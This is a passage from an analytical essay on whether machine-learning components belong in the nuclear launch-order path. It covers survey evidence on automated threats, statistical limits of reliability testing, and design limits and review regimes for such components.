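Within a month, O'Brien (2019) replied in *Whither Skynet?* that the idea "should remain a dead issue". The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published a different approach to the same problem. It identifies two disasters: an uncertain President does not respond to a real attack, or he responds to a false alarm with missiles that nobody can recall. An automated response would help with the first but could make the second more likely. Carnegie proposes giving the President a "decide-under-attack" option, so that he does not have to choose between launching immediately and doing nothing. This resembles the conditional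 order that Admiral Winnefeld has suggested.

Lowther and McGiffin describe another alternative: forces that can survive a first strike, such as missiles on trucks and trains. They object that relying on these forces would mean accepting many American deaths and might not save the leadership. But the forces would remove much of the need to launch quickly, as submarines already do. A fast automated system is most useful for missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, and a fast launch leaves people the least time to discover a false alarm.

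A state that fears decapitation could also preserve its ability to retaliate without a learned component, through advance orders to commanders or carefully limited conditional orders. These carry their own risks, as LeMay's remarks suggest, but they do not require software to judge whether an unfamiliar pattern of data is a nuclear attack.

Even limited automation could matter. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* warns that AI could gradually take over assessing enemy moves and narrowing responses while people keep the final say, though it finds nothing in the Pentagon's plans that resembles the machines in films. Davis's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019) argues more generally that priorities should differ from those of the Cold War, and that governments should avoid reviving dangerous features that once seemed necessary.

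### Would automated threats work?

A government might also automate its forces to frighten an opponent. A threat to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe because the rival could retaliate, but a machine that fires automatically does not factor in retaliation unless someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes such threats more persuasive.

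Respondents in Britain read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia and Vladimir Putin gives NATO a vague warning. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version of the threat, Putin controlled the launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected such an attack. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and said whether they would support the attack.

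The first study surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, each of whom saw one of the two explicit threats. The second surveyed about 1,060 in February 2024. It dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision, which made any effect of automation harder to find. The third, in October 2024, used the same milder wording with 117 members of parliament (MPs), who all read both explicit threats in random order.

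| Effect of automating the explicit threat | First public study | Second public study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower: 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Lower, not significant | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use by mistake | 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |

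Making the threat explicit affected the MPs more than automating it did. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 34 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat under Putin's control, and 39 per cent after the automated one. Automation made them less willing to cross the line, but by only 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The nine-percentage-point difference comes from dividing the same answers into support and all other responses.

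Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a new technology that nobody can bargain with, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to a machine. Their 2026 article says without qualification that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The public did find automated threats more credible, but the MPs did not.

The scenario also gave automation an advantage it might lack in practice. Respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its rivals of this, and the researchers acknowledge that uncertainty could weaken the threat. Perimeter is not evidence that such threats work either, because the Soviet Union did not try to explain the basic principles of its command procedures to the United States.

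A threat can be fully credible even if the system behind it is unsafe. Credibility here is what an opponent believes would happen after crossing a line. Safety depends largely on how often the system would launch when nobody had crossed that line, which a survey cannot measure.

The public's answers suggest that "always" and "never" can conflict. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a deliberate launch by about 12 points and of a mistaken one by about 13. If both risks rise equally, giving in to the threat avoids no more danger than before, unless it also persuades the other side to switch the automated system off. People may still back down because the situation frightens them more. Schwartz and Horowitz recognize that this fear could help a government coerce others, but they warn that their findings do not suggest states should adopt such systems.

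### Whose risk counts?

A country whose command system is easy to destroy has more reason to let either the existing path or a learned component launch its weapons. If an attack in the first example would break the existing path half the time, the chance of a false deny would be 0.5 instead of 0.001. Adding the component under the either-suffices rule would cut this to 0.005. The component would then reduce the government's expected harm whenever *W* was below about 50, whereas the earlier threshold was 0.1. Such a government could rationally accept a component that a country with more secure communications would reject.

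That conclusion depends on whose harm the government counts. Suppose it counts only its own people, including those who would die in retaliation for a false launch, and sets *W* at 10. If a false enable would do nine times as much harm abroad as at home, and a false deny would do harm only at home, counting everyone raises *W* to 100. The component is then worth having for the government that installs it but not for the world as a whole. People in the target country and its neighbours would bear most of the harm without having a say in the decision.

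Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis increases the risk of unintended escalation, even if neither side formally crosses a red line. A learned component with the same authority would create the same kind of danger for a rival, though its errors might be harder to anticipate.

A component that could only veto orders would avoid the extra false enables, but it would not help a government that feared losing its leaders. Other countries can do more to reduce that fear. According to Lowther and McGiffin, after the United States learned of Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. A rival that believes such a signal has less reason to expect decapitation and less to gain from a machine that can launch without its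 leaders.

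## What tests or design limits could make such a component acceptable?

No practical test can show that a learned component with the power to send a launch order would almost never send a false one. Engineers can instead limit what the component can do, so that its errors do less harm and they have less to prove by testing. This approach could plausibly make a component acceptable if it only relays orders and holds no keys, but not if it generates orders and can release the codes.

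### Three billion trials

Suppose a component has the same probability *p* of failing each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes *N* trials in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ᴺ ≈ e⁻ᵖᴺ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *pN* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*N*. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99 per cent confidence.

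| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure (95% confidence) | Time on one computer at ten trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 9.5 years |

The last row is only a reference point, because the one-in-a-billion limit on accidental detonation does not cover mistaken orders, and no public standard seems to set a figure for those. If one trial fails, supporting the same claim takes about 4.7 billion trials.

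Sandia's engineers must be able to identify the critical parameters of a weapon's safety feature, analyse them, and show that each manufactured part meets them. They do not rely on repeated tests. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 per cent confidence that one safety subsystem meets its target failure probability of one in a thousand, and only for one set of conditions. Engineers can meet Sandia's requirement for the moving parts of a strong link, but not for a neural network, because nobody can identify the weights that make it reject false orders.

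Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic argument about the limits of software testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They count arming nuclear warheads among life-critical uses, and consider a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

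Finding and fixing faults does not reduce the failure rate enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Repair is even harder in machine learning. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that engineers cannot adjust a network's parameters to remove one particular wrong answer, because they do not know where the network went wrong. They can retrain the network, but that produces a new version with an unmeasured failure rate.

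Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly, and the enabling path fits it. A flight-control computer takes ten or more inputs a second, so even a tiny error rate per input adds up quickly. If a system received only one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time would fall from over a million years to 16 days. Real launch orders are extremely rare, and a validator could judge each one in a fraction of a second. A thousand computers could run three billion trials in three and a half days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also finds that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts that it is practical in every case.

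Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubts then shift to the test equipment and to the method of deciding whether each answer was right. Those doubts are severe for a component that judges launch orders, and they are a bigger obstacle than the number of trials.

### When trials do not resemble a crisis

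The 3/*N* rule holds only if the trials follow the same distribution as the inputs in service, and Ladkin insists on this strictly. He describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Records of past use usually leave that combination out, so a buyer could see an excellent record and then find that the software failed whenever the combination came up. In another of his cases, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

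Engineers measure a validator's false denies by testing it on genuine orders, and its false enables by testing it on false orders. They can write realistic genuine orders because the military defines the formats, but nobody knows what a representative false order looks like. The best-documented example, the alert of 1971, was not a launch order. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that some safety-critical data is too dangerous to collect. Hruby and Miller expect engineers to use simulated data to fill such gaps in the data for nuclear systems. A simulator could produce billions of false orders, but only of the kinds its designers had thought of.

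Suppose one in 1,000 false orders is of a kind the simulator never produced, and the component accepts half of those. It would then accept at least one false order in 2,000, even if it had made no errors in three billion simulated trials. That is 500,000 times the rate the trials seem to establish.

Simulated orders also tend to resemble one another. If they came in groups of 1,000 so similar that the component would get all or none of them right, three billion trials would count as only three million, and the bound would rise to one in a million. Engineers can at least control the component's memory. Ladkin explains that some protection systems in nuclear power plants suit this kind of statistics because they return to the same initial state after each use. So would a classifier that retains nothing between messages, but not an agent that remembers earlier ones.

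Conditions can also change while the component stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous car driving the same roads in different seasons, where evidence from one season can make engineers overconfident about the next. A nuclear crisis would differ from peacetime far more than one season differs from another. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn that repeatedly tuning military AI for one setting can make it worse in others. They are writing about autonomous weapons, but a validator that engineers adjusted after every exercise might likewise perform well in exercises and worse in a real crisis.

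The calculation fails against a deliberate attacker, who can look for the one message in a trillion that random testing would almost certainly miss. Engineers can ask skilled people to search for such messages, but a search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as the searchers were good, and it does not yield a failure rate.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) want engineers to have a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), argues that the field has drifted from "safe use of AI" towards "safe AI" and should return to safe use. On the enabling path, safe use would mean that the whole path stays safe even if the AI component fails far more often than once in a billion.

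### Five limits on the design

| Limit | Failure it removes | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep codes and enabling signals out of the component | A valid order that the component forges or releases by itself | People with the codes acting on its mistakes, and blocked orders |
| Put a simple, fully checked device or an independently informed person after it | Output that breaks a written rule or contradicts what the person knows | Wrong output that satisfies the rule, and mistakes the person shares |
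| Let it only stop or flag a message | False enables that it would cause alone | Legitimate orders blocked or delayed |
| Freeze and re-certify each version | Unnoticed changes in behaviour after an update | Faults already present, and changes in the world |
| Keep a path that works without it | Loss of every order when it fails | False orders, including any that use the other path |

The most valuable limit is keeping the codes and signals out of the component, because it cannot release what it does not have. Brewer lists storing no information about human intent as one way to keep safety features independent. For a learned component, this also means keeping genuine signals out of the training data. Both a relay and a generator that only drafts orders can work under this limit. However, officers who trust a wrong draft from the generator will add the codes themselves.

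A device placed after the generator could catch some wrong drafts. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal mathematical verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind, which favours a small device with a few written rules. For example, an officer who heard the President could enter the chosen plan separately, and the device would pass the draft only if the two matched. Assume there are 50 plans, the generator picks a wrong one once in 10,000 orders, and the officer enters a wrong one once in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 49 plans, both will choose the same wrong plan about once in 490 million orders. If they tend to confuse the same similar plans, and so choose the same wrong plan half the time when both are wrong, this rises to once in 20 million. They will disagree about once in 900 orders, which delays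 the order while officers find the mistake.

The device can establish only that the two entries match. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that a formal check is sound only relative to its written specification, which may not capture what people wanted. The device could not detect that the officer had misheard the President, or that the President had given no order at all, though a person with independent information might. The same paper notes that a person's recorded approval gives a result authority but does not make it correct.

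A second learned component would be a poor substitute for the simple device, because the two learned components might not fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 separately written versions of one program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Testing cannot establish independence when failures are very rare. Two independent versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably not reveal it.

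Testing is much easier if the component can only stop or flag messages. If it misses a false order, the path is no worse than it would be without the component, so engineers no longer need to test it on billions of false orders. They mainly need to measure how often it blocks genuine ones. To show with 95 per cent confidence that this happens less than once in 1,000 times, they would need to run 3,000 realistic orders without a wrong rejection. A programme of exercises could include that many, though it could not reproduce a wartime network.

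This reasoning assumes that people keep checking as carefully as they did before. If the validator misses one false order in 100, but the people around it relax so much that they let through more than 100 times as many false orders as before, the path becomes less safe overall. A hostile state may also target the veto to block its enemy's orders. Officers could be allowed to override the veto, but they may not have time to do so. A validator that only flags suspect orders avoids this problem, although crews may ignore frequent flags or treat the absence of a flag as approval.

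Freezing the component matters because test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. The Department of the Air Force already treats some ordinary equipment used with nuclear weapons as certified only in its original, unmodified condition and its intended environment. Changes that could affect its software or positive control need approval. If engineers treat a learned component the same way, an update cannot change its behaviour unnoticed, and they can detect tampering by comparing the installed copy with the certified one.

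Freezing the component doesn't remove a fault or hidden trigger that was present at certification. It also leaves known weaknesses in place until certifiers approve a replacement, which starts with no test record. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* proposes a cautious way to carry over part of the old evidence when conditions change. But its example is an unchanged vehicle operating in a new season, and retraining a network is a bigger change.

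A path that bypasses the component works well if the component is a relay, because the receiver still authenticates whatever arrives over the fixed routes. Crews would need to practise using the bypass to keep up their skills. The bypass works less well if the component is a validator that can veto orders, because someone with genuine codes could use it to send a false order. Making the bypass easier to use would therefore make the veto less effective against such a person.

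Even with all five limits, approving each part does not establish that the whole path is safe. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that component tests, hazard analysis and change control remain useful for AI agents, but none alone can support a claim about a long sequence of actions. The gap should be smaller for a classifier with only two outputs, but safety also depends on what the crew does with them.

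### Exclusion, bounded use and fail-safe reviews

One response is to keep all learned components off the enabling path. When nobody can demonstrate the required reliability, Littlewood and Strigini see three choices: deploy the system with limited confidence, do not deploy it, or openly accept a less strict requirement, which they regard as a social and political decision about risk. Exclusion is easy to state and needs no estimate of failure rates. The case for it is strongest for generators, where machine learning would add little. It has a larger drawback for relays, where a learned component might find a way through a damaged network that fixed routing would miss.

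Hruby and Miller favour something closer to partial exclusion. They would avoid automated retaliatory launch and want nuclear-armed states to declare limits or prohibitions on AI, but they consider its use in communications relatively low-risk. They also cite Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green's prediction that AI in nuclear systems will probably be rule-based because the consequences of failure are so severe. If that prediction is right, states could keep learned components out of the signal path through caution, without a formal ban.

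Lin offers principles for bounded use under human control. He thinks having a human somewhere in the loop is not enough. In his example, a fully automated chain ends with a confident recommendation to a national leader who has no other information. He lists six conditions that each make a use of AI in the nuclear enterprise less risky. He does not apply them to the roles on the enabling path, but the results would look roughly like this.

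| Lin's condition | Relay without keys | Veto-only validator | Generator that releases codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | No | No | No |
| Similar commercial use | Yes, in network routing | Partly, in fraud detection | No |
| Time for human review | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Clear right answer | Mostly, since a message arrives or does not | For identity, but not for intent | Only with an independent record of the decision |
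| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, with fixed routes | Yes, if officers can override it | Depends on the design |
| Independent way to limit the damage | Yes, authentication and fixed routes | Yes, an override, if there is time | Very little once the crew has acted |

The conditions rank the options sensibly, with the relay first and the generator last. Lin says that a use that meets more conditions is more likely to make sense, but that they can't be added into a single score, so whether the relay is good enough remains open. He also calls a use less risky if it meets even one condition. That seems too generous for the enabling path, because a successful commercial product is weak support for a component whose failure could start a nuclear war.

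In her September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Isabelle Williams recommends fail-safe reviews. These comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews aim to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. She wants every nuclear-armed country to update them for AI. Reviewers might find a learned component that had entered the signal path through a shared network, or two separately approved components that had come to depend on each other.

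Finding qualified reviewers would be difficult. Williams writes that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Sandia's safety assessors are a good model for independence. According to Brewer, their funding and managers are separate from the designers', and they can challenge any aspect of a weapon's safety throughout its life. Reviewers of an AI component would still need suitable criteria, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that current certification procedures offer little clarity on standards for AI.

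A review also cannot supply evidence that testing has not produced, and it can quickly go out of date. If reviewers came every five years and engineers updated the component every month, 59 of every 60 versions would enter service without a review. Periodic reviews therefore depend on keeping the component unchanged between them.

The three positions are compatible for much of the signal path. A government could ban learned components from holding or releasing codes, allow a frozen relay alongside fixed routes, and have independent reviewers check for violations. Validators are harder to agree on, because one that could stop a misuse of genuine codes might also reject the only genuine order it ever receives.

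### Humans and old software also err

Supporters of AI can fairly object that the present path is imperfect too. The operator in 1971 and the employee in Hawaii in 2018 both sent false alerts without machine learning. Butler and Finelli's argument is about conventional software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the aviation standard of the time required a very low failure probability, but because nobody could prove it, software was certified by another, insufficient method. They acknowledge that some people called this description a caricature. If certifiers accept unproven software elsewhere, requiring proof for a learned component looks like a double standard.

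Littlewood and Strigini explain that careful design and verification give grounds for believing that a program has no faults at all, which is a different claim from saying that it rarely fails. The claim of no faults is believable for a short program with a few written rules, and much less so for a network that works by statistical inference. But they also complain that nobody collects data on how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false, so the advantage of written rules is plausible but poorly measured.

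To compare the component fairly with people, researchers would give it and human crews the same messages under similar conditions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) accepts a reliability claim only if it comes with a clear definition of failure, specified operating conditions and documented evidence. Researchers would have to record wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, and count every failure, including those a later check caught. They would also need to compare crews working with the component against crews working alone, because the component's score does not show how people will respond to it.

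The comparison would take many trials. Suppose crews accept one false order in 1,000 and the component accepts one in 2,000. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need to test the crews and the component on about 47,000 false orders each. The component could finish its share in under two hours. No military could send its crews that many realistic false launch orders, and the crews would soon learn to expect them if it tried.

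No public dataset seems to come close to this, and even STRATCOM's secret reliability figures cover only valid orders.

The military could start by running a component silently alongside crews in exercises, with no power to affect an order, and recording every disagreement between the component and the crews. At 1,000 exercise orders a year, collecting 3,000 would take three years, and engineers would have to leave the component unchanged throughout. The results would help estimate false denies in peacetime but would reveal very little about false enables in a crisis.
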